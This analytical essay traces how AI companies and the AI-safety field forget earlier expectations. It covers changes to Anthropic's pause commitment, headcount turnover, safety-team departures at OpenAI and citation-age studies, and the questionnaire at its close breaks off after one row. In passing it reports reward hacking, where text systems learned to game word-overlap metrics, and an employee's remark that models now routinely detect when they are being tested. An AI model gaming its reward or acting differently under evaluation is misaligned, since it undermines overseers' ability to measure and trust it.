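| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Pause training of equally or more capable models until ASL-3 security is in place; interim measures allowed for existing models |
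| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No change listed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Same as 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Delay required in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adds that the company may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change listed |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No change listed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same two scenarios; the company "would strongly consider pausing" in others |

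Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the pause but added more ways to avoid it. If the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete it. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2023, the corresponding exception had covered only an extreme emergency. Version 2.2 kept both the pause and the footnote.

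The larger change came with version 3.0, under which Anthropic commits to delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the model is safe, and it would delay until it matched them. Neither scenario covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, where Anthropic could pause but has not committed to doing so.

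Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the latest models. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Whether these reasons are good does not depend on whether anyone has forgotten the earlier wording.

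In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. It adds that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The policy does contain such a warning from version 2.0 onwards. The emergency clause of 2023 was much narrower, which is easy to miss if one remembers the later footnote and assumes it was there from the start. There is a further dispute about what Anthropic's staff told people in conversation, which the policy's text cannot settle.

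Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have honoured the original commitment in a hard case. Its public log of the policy lists no pause up to the rewrite. The company says that when models came close to a threshold and the tests were unclear, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It then rewrote the commitment before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest.

Current documents acknowledge this expectation more openly than the other three. Anthropic states in the introduction to version 3.4 that its previous policy committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did, and that this has changed. A changelog covers every version, and the public log links to the old texts. But the post announcing version 3.0 explains the change at length without using the word "pause", and the changelog entry for the 2023 policy reads only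 "Initial version". An employee who joined last summer and read the current policy would learn that Anthropic had given up an unconditional standard, but would have to open the 2023 document to find the sentence about pausing.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the six-week delay came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. Whatever the motive, Anthropic held a model back even after narrowing its written commitment to pause, which is a reason to check a company's conduct as well as its wording.

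### What else was in the 2023 policy

Someone who recovered only the commitment to pause would see a story of decline. A fairer method is to choose a document, then record every checkable expectation in it before looking up what happened. Here are six more expectations from the 2023 policy.

| Expectation in September 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards may become relevant in a year or two | Anthropic activated them in May 2025, 20 months later |
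| Meeting ASL-3 will be difficult and take substantial effort and investment | In 2026 the company judged that it had been feasible at reasonable cost |
| Early signs of autonomous replication should trigger ASL-3 | In October 2024 the company decided that the level it had chosen did not warrant this |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities will take place at least every three months | One round was three days late, and the company changed the interval to six months |
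| Anthropic will define warning signs for ASL-4 before it trains ASL-3 models | It dropped this in March 2025 as needlessly complex |
| Most changes to the policy will be incremental | Most were, but version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite |

The third row is the best example here of an expectation that was too pessimistic. In 2023, a model would have reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to gathering resources and surviving without human help. Thirteen months later, Anthropic concluded that this level of ability did not call for such strict safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. If Anthropic is right, anyone who recovered the old threshold and demanded its return would be asking for protection against the wrong thing. But the threshold would have constrained Anthropic itself, so an outsider would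 want independent evidence before relying on its judgment.

The second row is harder to interpret. It suggests another case of excessive pessimism, but a task can be both difficult and affordable. The company also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 requirements, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, so the standard it found affordable was slightly narrower than the one it had expected to be hard.

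A defender of the company could show the opposite bias by picking out the first three rows and concluding that people in 2023 were good at predicting dates and otherwise worried too much. Reading the whole list guards against both biases, but only for one document from one company. To describe what the field expected, a researcher would need to choose documents from several developers and their critics, using a rule fixed in advance.

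Bias is easier to avoid while the outcome is still unknown. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and its six-week delay should end or be extended at about the same time. Anyone can record both statements now, with their dates and conditions, and decide in advance what would count as failure.

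## Counting who arrived and who left

The next step after recovering an old expectation is to find out how many people now in the field or company were there when it was current. The larger the share who arrived later, the more exposed the group is to generational amnesia. High exposure doesn't prove amnesia, since a staff made up almost entirely of newcomers could know its history well. Finding out what newcomers believe takes a separate test, but counting is easy and shows where that test is most worth running.

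The calculation is simple:

veterans' share = (headcount at the earlier date − those who have since left) ÷ present headcount

Suppose a company had 100 employees in 2020, has lost 20 of them and now employs 400. The 80 remaining veterans make up 20% of its staff. Outsiders rarely know how many people have left, but they can calculate an upper limit from the two headcounts. If nobody had left, the share would be 100 ÷ 400, or 25%.

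### AI safety since 2022

One researcher estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety research in 2022, and 100 in other AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. (One full-time equivalent is a full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.) The same researcher's estimates for September 2025 were about 600 and 500. The total rose from 400 to 1,100, so at least 700 of the posts in 2025, or 64%, were additional even if nobody had left. At least half of the technical posts were additional, compared with at least 80% of the others, so fewer people could remember an old expectation about policy than one about research.

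These numbers are rough. The researcher searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI tool, then made an intuitive guess for each from its website, staff profiles and publications. Readers soon found errors. The list had 10 technical posts for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there put the number at 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 posts belonged on the list. One organisation appeared twice. The estimate also leaves out many Chinese groups, academics who work on safety without using the label, and people who spend only part of their time on it.

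If the researcher missed the same kinds of people in both years, the omissions may not distort the share much. A bigger problem is that the second search was more thorough. Some of the organisations it added already existed in 2022, so part of the apparent growth comes from finding them. Using only the 2025 list avoids this. From that list, the researcher estimated that technical posts grew by 21% a year and the others by about 30%, which implies about 570 posts in 2022 instead of 400. The additional share then falls to just under half. But this is probably too low, because the method counts each organisation at its 2025 size in every year since its founding, and most organisations start small. The true share is probably between a half and two-thirds.

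Extrapolating those growth rates for both kinds of work gives nearly 1,400 posts by late 2026. One reader thought growth was already slowing in 2025, but the researcher replied that 2025 wasn't over yet.

Some of these newcomers to AI safety are veterans of AI. An engineer who built language models from 2018 and moved into safety in 2024 may remember well what those models did but know little about what safety researchers expected of them. Whether this engineer counts as a veteran depends on which expectation is in question.

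### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two developers have grown much faster than the field of AI safety.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| May 2024 | a little over 1,000 | |
| September 2024 | about 1,700 | |
| End of 2024 | | about 940 |
| Mid-2025 | over 3,000 | |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | |
| 30 September 2026 | | about 5,300 |

The figures for 2023 come from The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic's last two figures are the most reliable, because *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) took them from the registration filing for Anthropic's public share offering. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in such filings. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives the same revenue per employee. OpenAI's figure for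 March 2026 is less certain. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) repeats it from the *Financial Times*, which relied on two unnamed people, who also said that OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 staff by the end of the year.

OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, shortly after the end-of-2022 cutoff between veterans and newcomers. If all of them had stayed, they would have made up 8% of the staff in March 2026. Anthropic's 85 employees would likewise have made up 1.6% of its staff in September 2026, or one veteran for every 61 newcomers. In AI safety as a whole, by the researcher's original figures, there could have been one veteran for every two newcomers. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because their totals include salespeople and lawyers, who don't particularly need to know what safety researchers expected in 2022.

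Anthropic made its commitment to pause in September 2023, when it had at most about 300 employees, so at least 94% of its September 2026 staff joined later. More than four-fifths also joined after the company rewrote its policy in October 2024. They may have read the old versions of the policy, but they were not there for the discussions that produced them.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described this kind of growth in a blog post after leaving. He wrote that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and over 3,000 a year later, when he was "in the top 30% by tenure" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025). *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) repeats the figures. They are consistent with each other, since about a third of the staff would have been there longer than French-Owen if nobody had left, and a few departures would bring that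 down to 30%. The figures are too round to show how many people left.

After one year, French-Owen had been at OpenAI longer than about 70% of his colleagues. At a company growing this fast, Omar, who joined in 2024, would soon be seen as a veteran. Newer colleagues would ask him how things used to be, and he would tell them in good faith that models had always made things up.

### The letter of November 2023

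In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned to the job after most of the staff signed an open letter supporting him. The letter is a public list of people who worked at a frontier developer on a known date. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) reports that a data company, Live Data Technologies, looked up all 702 signatories in public employment data, including LinkedIn profiles. By September 2024, only 41 of them (6%) had left.

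The other 661 signatories made up 39% of OpenAI's staff of about 1,700. Ten months earlier, the signatories had been 91% of a staff of about 770. If the same 41 people had left and OpenAI had hired nobody, the signatories would still have been 91% of the staff. If nobody had left but the company had still grown to 1,700, the signatories would have been 41%. Hiring therefore caused almost all of the fall in their share.

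By March 2026 the 661's share had fallen further, to at most 15% of the 4,500 people who worked at OpenAI, and it would fall to at most 8% if the company grew to 8,000. A company of constant size would have to replace about 85% of its employees to bring the share down to 15%. Staff would notice turnover on that scale, but they are less likely to notice the same loss of shared memory in a growing company, where most of their old colleagues are still around.

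The analysis probably missed some departures, because people don't always update their profiles. But even if three times as many signatories had left, those remaining would still have made up 34% of the staff in September 2024. The list also excludes the 70 or so employees who did not sign, including several of the best-known people who left. If all of them had left too, total departures would have been about 14% of the November 2023 staff, still small compared with a workforce that more than doubled.

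### Thirty people

Turnover was low among the signatories but much higher in one small group at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, about 16 remained, so nearly half the group had left, compared with 6% of the signatories.

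Kokotajlo had left the company and become a public critic of it by the time he gave these numbers. He also decided who belonged to the group. However, Goldman names ten other researchers who had left in the preceding months, so the loss was substantial even if Kokotajlo's total is slightly wrong. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record in response but didn't give a different number.

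Even if all 30 people in this group had left, they would have added only about four percentage points to the departure rate of a staff of 770. But they were the people most likely to remember some expectations. Kokotajlo described OpenAI's opposition to a California bill on AI safety as "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". As he recalled it, the plan was to assess the long-term risks of AGI, get companies to commit in advance to what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and use the results as a template for regulation. A salesperson who joined OpenAI in 2021 would count as a veteran in a company-wide calculation but might never have heard of this plan. Kokotajlo's account is from memory and needs a document from 2022 to confirm it.

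A count should therefore give the share for the people who held the expectation or had to act on it, as well as for the whole company. For a commitment to pause, that group might be the people who wrote the policy, the executives who approved it and the staff who test models.

The positions that veterans hold also matter. At most 1.6% of Anthropic's staff date from before 2023, but they include the people in charge. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. At OpenAI, only three of the 11 co-founders remained in September 2024, and one of those was on extended leave. Early staff make up a smaller share of the workforce at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but Anthropic's leadership has more continuity with its past. Founders can also forget,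 and those who remember a promise may have reasons not to mention it.

### Team closures and departures at OpenAI

Since 2024, OpenAI has closed or reorganised several teams that worked on safety. Close press coverage of these changes makes OpenAI the easiest company to study, but it does not show that OpenAI has lost more knowledge than its competitors.

The first was the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left to start his own company. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining members had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Also in May, OpenAI announced a new committee to make recommendations on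 safety and security.

The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, followed in October 2024. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, left after six years, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI reassigned the rest of the team within the company.

A month earlier, OpenAI had put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new Mission Alignment team, which was supposed to keep the company's work in line with its aim of benefiting all of humanity. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026, after about 17 months, and made Achiam its chief futurist. OpenAI said the team's members were still doing similar work. 吕 presents Achiam's new post as largely nominal, with no power to review products before release.

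Achiam announced in July 2026 that he would leave OpenAI at the end of the month. He had joined as an intern in 2017 and stayed for nearly nine years, so he was there when it released GPT-2 in stages. He gave no specific reason, but said he had thought about leaving for a long time and could pursue the same mission outside a leading AI company.

Johannes Heidecke's departure became public a few days later. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. He left after a reorganisation in which the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis and became the third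 person to run safety systems since 2024.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports two more departures. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. The company lost more memory with some of these departures than with others, though press coverage groups them all together. Bakalar arrived long after ChatGPT's release. Achiam and Heidecke were both there before it, as were at most one in 12 of the people OpenAI employed in March 2026.

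OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly described that summer's departures as part of a change in corporate focus, and an unnamed source told Axios that the company was removing underperforming leaders. Both were talking about a wider group that included the chief revenue officer, so their remarks do not explain why any particular safety researcher left.

The most recent case is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the story and added OpenAI's response: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and both sides seem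 to agree that different senior people are responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team.

If so, the veterans' share did not change. A reorganisation like this can still make knowledge harder to find. When one team handles every kind of catastrophic risk, a newcomer who wants to know why a danger threshold was set at a certain level has an obvious place to ask. After a split, the people who remember may be in three departments, and each may know only part of the answer. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture, though Jain may have it if OpenAI's account is right.

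News that a team has closed is a poor guide to how much knowledge a company has lost. The team's members may all have stayed at the company, or a team may keep its name after everyone in it has been replaced. An outsider with access to the company should ask who was on the team at an earlier and a later date, and count how many of the earlier members still work on the same subject.

### Where the leavers went

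Some people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, its closest competitor. Leike, the co-founder John Schulman and the safety researcher Steven Bills did so in 2024, and *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) notes that several other former employees had done the same by July 2026. Others, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, have gone to outside organisations that test models.

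When someone makes such a move, OpenAI loses a veteran but the field does not. Knowledge can therefore be lost at a company while people elsewhere in the field still remember it well, which is a reason to calculate the veterans' share for both. If the share is low at the company and much higher in the field, the company's staff may be able to learn the old expectation simply by asking someone outside.

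Former employees are often freer to talk than current ones, though many are still bound by confidentiality agreements. Some left because they disagreed with the company, which may colour their recollections. Their departure also changes the average opinion among those who remain. Former employees are also no longer around to answer a new colleague's questions informally. Someone who joins OpenAI's safety staff this month could read Leike's resignation posts, but would have to contact someone at a competitor to ask what the Superalignment team had expected to achieve.

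Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who was at OpenAI when it released GPT-2. Sutskever, Schulman and now Achiam have also left OpenAI, so someone who wants to know what OpenAI's staff expected in 2019 may find more people to ask at Anthropic.

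## Testing whether newcomers start from a lower baseline

Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic arrived after 2022, but nobody seems to have published a test, like the one Papworth and colleagues ran in Yorkshire, of what they believe about the years before. The best substitute is citation age, the number of years between a paper and the works it cites, which roughly indicates how far back researchers in a field look.

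### Old papers in new reference lists

Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied citations in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They defined "citational amnesia" as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from more than a few years ago. Only an expert can judge which old papers were good and relevant, and how many would have been enough, so they measured citation age instead. If a paper from 2020 cites one work from 2018 and another from 2010, its references are two and ten years old, with a mean of six.

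The data came from about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language research. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of cited works rose for most of the period from 1990 to 2014, then fell sharply. Works at least ten years old made up about 30% of references in 2014 and 17.5% in 2021.

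However, reference lists also grew by 42% over those seven years. For every 100 references in 2014, 30 were old. The same number of papers in 2021 would have had 142 references, 25 of them old. Authors cited slightly less old work and far more new work, and the increase in new work accounts for most of the fall in the old papers' share.

A missing reference is weak evidence of ignorance. Researchers stop citing ideas that everyone knows, and they cite some papers mainly because they use the tools those papers describe. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that 46.7% of the papers added to the ACL Anthology in 2021 cited BERT, a language model from 2018. Reference lists also reveal little about expectations. An engineer could cite the GPT-2 paper without knowing that OpenAI released the model in stages.

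### Forgetting or growth?

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, asked whether language research was unusual. They examined about 300,000 papers from 15 fields that researchers had posted on the website arXiv between 2013 and 2022. Citation age fell in all four of the AI fields they studied. It changed little on average elsewhere in computer science, and rose in several fields outside it. These are the mean ages in years for AI:

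| Year | General AI | Language | Vision | Machine learning | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| 2014 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| 2016 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2018 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 2020 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 2022 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

The headline fall from above 12 years to below 7 is partly due to general AI, whose papers cited unusually old work in 2013. The field had more than twice as many papers that year as in 2014, so the 2013 set may have been unusual. Without general AI, the average still fell a lot, from 10.5 years to 6.6. The database that supplied the reference lists also omits some references and gets others wrong, especially for older publications, so the trend is more reliable than the exact ages.

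Nguyen and Eger think the fall is a natural result of how quickly AI researchers produce new work. If researchers chose their references at random from the past ten years, and the field published the same number of papers every year, the average reference would be 5.5 years old. If output grew by half every year, roughly the rate for language papers in Nguyen and Eger's data, the average would be 2.8 years, because more of the available papers would be recent and not because anyone had forgotten the older ones.

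Steady growth in the number of papers keeps citation age low, but citation age keeps falling only if growth speeds up. When growth slows, citation age should rise again. The number of language papers in the data grew by only 8% in 2022, so citation age in the following years could test this explanation.

Researchers now use language models to help write papers, which complicates the test. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares the references that six models chose with those that people chose. For citations that contrast a paper's findings with other work, the five models with the clearest pattern chose references 1.5 to 3.1 years older than people did. A rise in citation age could therefore mean that growth had slowed, that people were reading more old papers, or that language models were choosing the references.

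In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) dispute that growth is the cause. They sampled papers from a database of about 240 million, covering 20 fields and the years from 1980 to 2023. In language research, the share of references more than ten years old had fallen by 12.8% from its peak in 2015, compared with falls of 5.5% in machine learning, 4.6% in linguistics and 2.8% in mathematics. The declines outside AI are small, but they suggest a cause besides AI's rapid growth.

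To allow for growth in the number of papers, Wahle and colleagues divided each field's mean citation age by log(V + 1), where V is the number of papers the field published that year. They report that the adjusted figure fell by 10.4% for language research, compared with 12.8% before the adjustment, and conclude that growth explains little of the trend.

But the published formula adjusts in the wrong direction. Suppose a field's mean citation age stays at ten years while its output rises from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000. The logarithm of output rises from 6.9 to 9.2, so the index falls by a quarter although citation age has not changed. In a growing field, the index should therefore fall by more than citation age. It could fall by less only if language research had shrunk since its peak or the researchers did not use the formula they printed. Either way, the 10.4% figure is poor evidence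 against Nguyen and Eger.

The correlations that Wahle and colleagues report are more useful. In computer science, citation age tended to rise as the number of papers grew between 2000 and 2010 (a correlation of 0.62), but tended to fall between 2010 and 2020 (−0.54). Growth therefore does not always make reference lists younger. Earlier researchers credit the web with making old papers easier to find, which may have outweighed the effect of growth in the first decade. However, these correlations use the size of a field, though its growth rate should matter more.

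Growth probably explains much of the fall in AI, though neither study establishes how much. Wahle and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest that pressure to publish, the spread of papers posted online before review, and reviewers who favour recent work may contribute.

People who entered AI after ChatGPT cannot have started the fall in citation age. In the ACL Anthology, it began after 2014. Over 90% of the fall that Nguyen and Eger found across the four AI fields had happened by 2020. Citation age then barely changed until their data ended in 2022, just as the new influx began.

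### The newcomers before ChatGPT

AI had many newcomers before 2022. According to *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), 44.9% of the people who published in the ACL Anthology in 2018 had never published there before, and the median author was in their second year of publishing there. The number of authors publishing each year rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Gururaja and colleagues say the number of first-time authors has risen exponentially since the mid-2010s. Citation age began to fall at about the same time.

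The two trends may be connected, but the citation studies don't separate newcomers' papers from veterans'. A first-time author is often a student whose supervisor helped choose the references. Some first-time authors had already published for years in other branches of AI.

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, and asked them to compare the field with how it was when they started. A senior researcher in industry said that most paper reviewers are now junior and "have not seen the effort that went into [earlier] papers". Another interviewee used to try to persuade students to build methods from scratch to understand them, but stopped because modern systems were too complicated. Students now get good results within an hour using standard software, so they have less need to learn how earlier systems worked.

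These are experienced people's opinions of newcomers, and they resemble the complaints that older professionals in many fields make about younger ones. Everyone interviewed had at least three publications, so the study provides little evidence of how much the newest researchers know. It does suggest that reviewers who don't know the older work may reward papers for rediscovering it.

A more direct test would compare papers on the same topic, from the same year and conference, by teams with different amounts of experience. If teams of only newcomers cited more recent work than teams with a veteran, that would be better evidence of generational amnesia than the field-wide trend. If both groups' references had become more recent at the same rate, the cause would more likely be something that affects everyone, such as the field's growth.

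*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) did divide researchers by experience, and it found this second pattern in where they publish. It reports that researchers who published on language both before and after 2020 changed where they published, and that the shift was essentially the same at every career stage. All of them had published before the ChatGPT boom, so the study doesn't cover people who arrived after it.

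Citation age also provides little evidence that company money makes researchers forget faster. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compared papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. References averaged 4.79 years old in papers with industry funding and 5.03 in papers with no funding, a gap of about three months. This measures what developers' staff read only indirectly, because companies also fund academics and publish some of their most important work outside conferences.

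### What reward-model researchers missed

Research on reward models is a more specific case. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. Typically, a developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains the reward model to predict their choices. The language model then produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An evaluation metric also scores text, but researchers use it mainly to measure how well a system performs.

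*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that people working on reward models have repeated mistakes already made in the older field of evaluation metrics. In papers from 2025, the works cited were on average 3.6 years old for reward models and 5.0 years old for evaluation metrics. Less than 10% of all citations were between the two fields.

One neglected lesson concerns reward hacking. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems to score well on metrics that counted the words a text shared with a human-written version. The systems learned to produce the right words in clumsy sentences. Researchers reduced the problem by combining these scores with ordinary training, and later by using metrics that compared meaning. In 2022, OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with a reward model. Gehrmann notes that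 the paper cited none of this earlier work on generating text and did not evaluate the reward model itself.

Another lesson comes from translation researchers, who have compared their text-scoring metrics with human judgments in regular competitions since the 2000s. They found that a metric can rank whole systems well but score individual answers badly, and they learned to check whether the size of a score means anything. Many tests of reward models report only how often the model picks the best answer, which can hide such problems.

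Gehrmann also ran a metric from 2022, tiny by current standards, on a recent test for reward models that required choosing the better of two translations. The test's creators had concluded that difficult translations called for more sophisticated methods. For translations from English into Chinese, the metric chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. It also beat GPT-4o on translations from English into German, by 68% to 61%. But it did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% from both languages, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. The original comparison had left out an existing tool that was useful for part of the problem.

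Gehrmann criticises an influential 2020 paper on reward models for summarising text because it ignored newer metrics and existing data on people's preferences. This shows that a field can miss relevant work, but not that newcomers were to blame. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-authored the paper, had also co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they were not new to AI or to reward hacking. Much of the neglected work was also recent, so people who worked on reward models may never have read it because it belonged to a neighbouring field, not because it was old.

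The difference in citation age can also be explained without amnesia. Current kinds of reward models became popular only around 2020, so papers about them have fewer old works on the same subject to cite. Gehrmann takes the low figure as a sign that the field is moving quickly and that new results soon make its tests obsolete.

### What newcomers may notice

Newcomers can also improve an organisation's knowledge. The organisation theorist James March modelled how in a 1991 paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. In his computer model, reality is a list of facts, and each employee has a correct belief, a false belief or no belief about each one. The organisation also has official beliefs, which March called its code. In each round, employees adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code moves towards the majority view of the employees who have more correct beliefs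 than it contains.

Without turnover, everyone eventually believes the same things, including the same mistakes, and learning stops. March then replaced some employees with recruits whose beliefs were random. On average, they knew less than the people they replaced, but some were right where the organisation was wrong. When employees adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover left the organisation better informed. Too much turnover made things worse, because people left before the organisation could learn from them. When employees adopted the code slowly, their beliefs stayed varied for longer, and turnover mostly did harm.

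The result fits AI companies only loosely. March kept the number of employees constant, while OpenAI and Anthropic have multiplied theirs. His recruits had independent beliefs, but many people entering AI have taken similar courses and used the same chatbots. The model also measures knowledge of the present, and a newcomer like Omar might notice that an accepted practice is dangerous without knowing that his company once prohibited it. His observation would still be valuable, since a company can correct a bad practice without remembering when it began.

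Jacob Coxon looks like a real example of an alarmed newcomer. He spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He resigned in September 2026 and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still held a stake in OpenAI. Someone with generational amnesia would have seen nothing strange about models knowing when someone is testing them, but Coxon said this had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

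However, Coxon counts as a newcomer only because the dividing line is the end of 2022. If he joined OpenAI by November 2023, then by March 2026 he had been there longer than at least four-fifths of its staff. He had also worked at two companies, so he could compare them in a way that many longer-serving employees cannot.

Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic also still saw the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon said that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but felt trapped in a race. He thought that staff at OpenAI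 had not fully absorbed what was at stake.

If Marks is right, senior staff have not become used to the danger. But this was one manager's impression, and a senior employee may have arrived recently. Asking AI researchers about the past and dividing their answers by years of experience would give better evidence. The research group AI Impacts asked about the future in its 2022 survey, which Nolan cites. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Dividing those answers by experience would show whether newcomers were more worried than veterans, but not whether the newcomers knew what people had expected before they arrived.

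Coxon's resignation was part of a wider protest. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to slow AI development deliberately. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how researchers pressed their employers that autumn to accept more regulation. After some of them criticised a political group that supports the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. OpenAI also backed bills in Illinois and California on transparency and independent audits. On 1 October the company fired three employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

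The researchers say their pressure helped change OpenAI's policies, while the company credits what it is seeing in its own technology. Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity, since companies can't easily replace the best of them. The report doesn't include how long they had worked in AI, so readers can't tell from it whether newcomers or veterans led the protests. If the names on the July letter are available, someone could look up when each person entered the field, as Live Data Technologies looked up the signatories of OpenAI's 2023 letter. If newcomers signed at a higher rate than veterans in similar jobs, that would support the idea that newcomers notice what veterans have stopped seeing.

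### A questionnaire for both cohorts

A questionnaire could test directly whether newcomers have a lower baseline. It would ask veterans and newcomers the same questions about 2019, 2023 and the present, and score their answers against documents from each period, as in the ecologists' procedure. The best questions have different answers for the past and the present. Here are some examples:

| Question | Answer in the records | Answer that assumes the past was like the present |
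|---|---|---|
| What misuse did OpenAI fear when it held back GPT-2 in 2019? | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Hacking |
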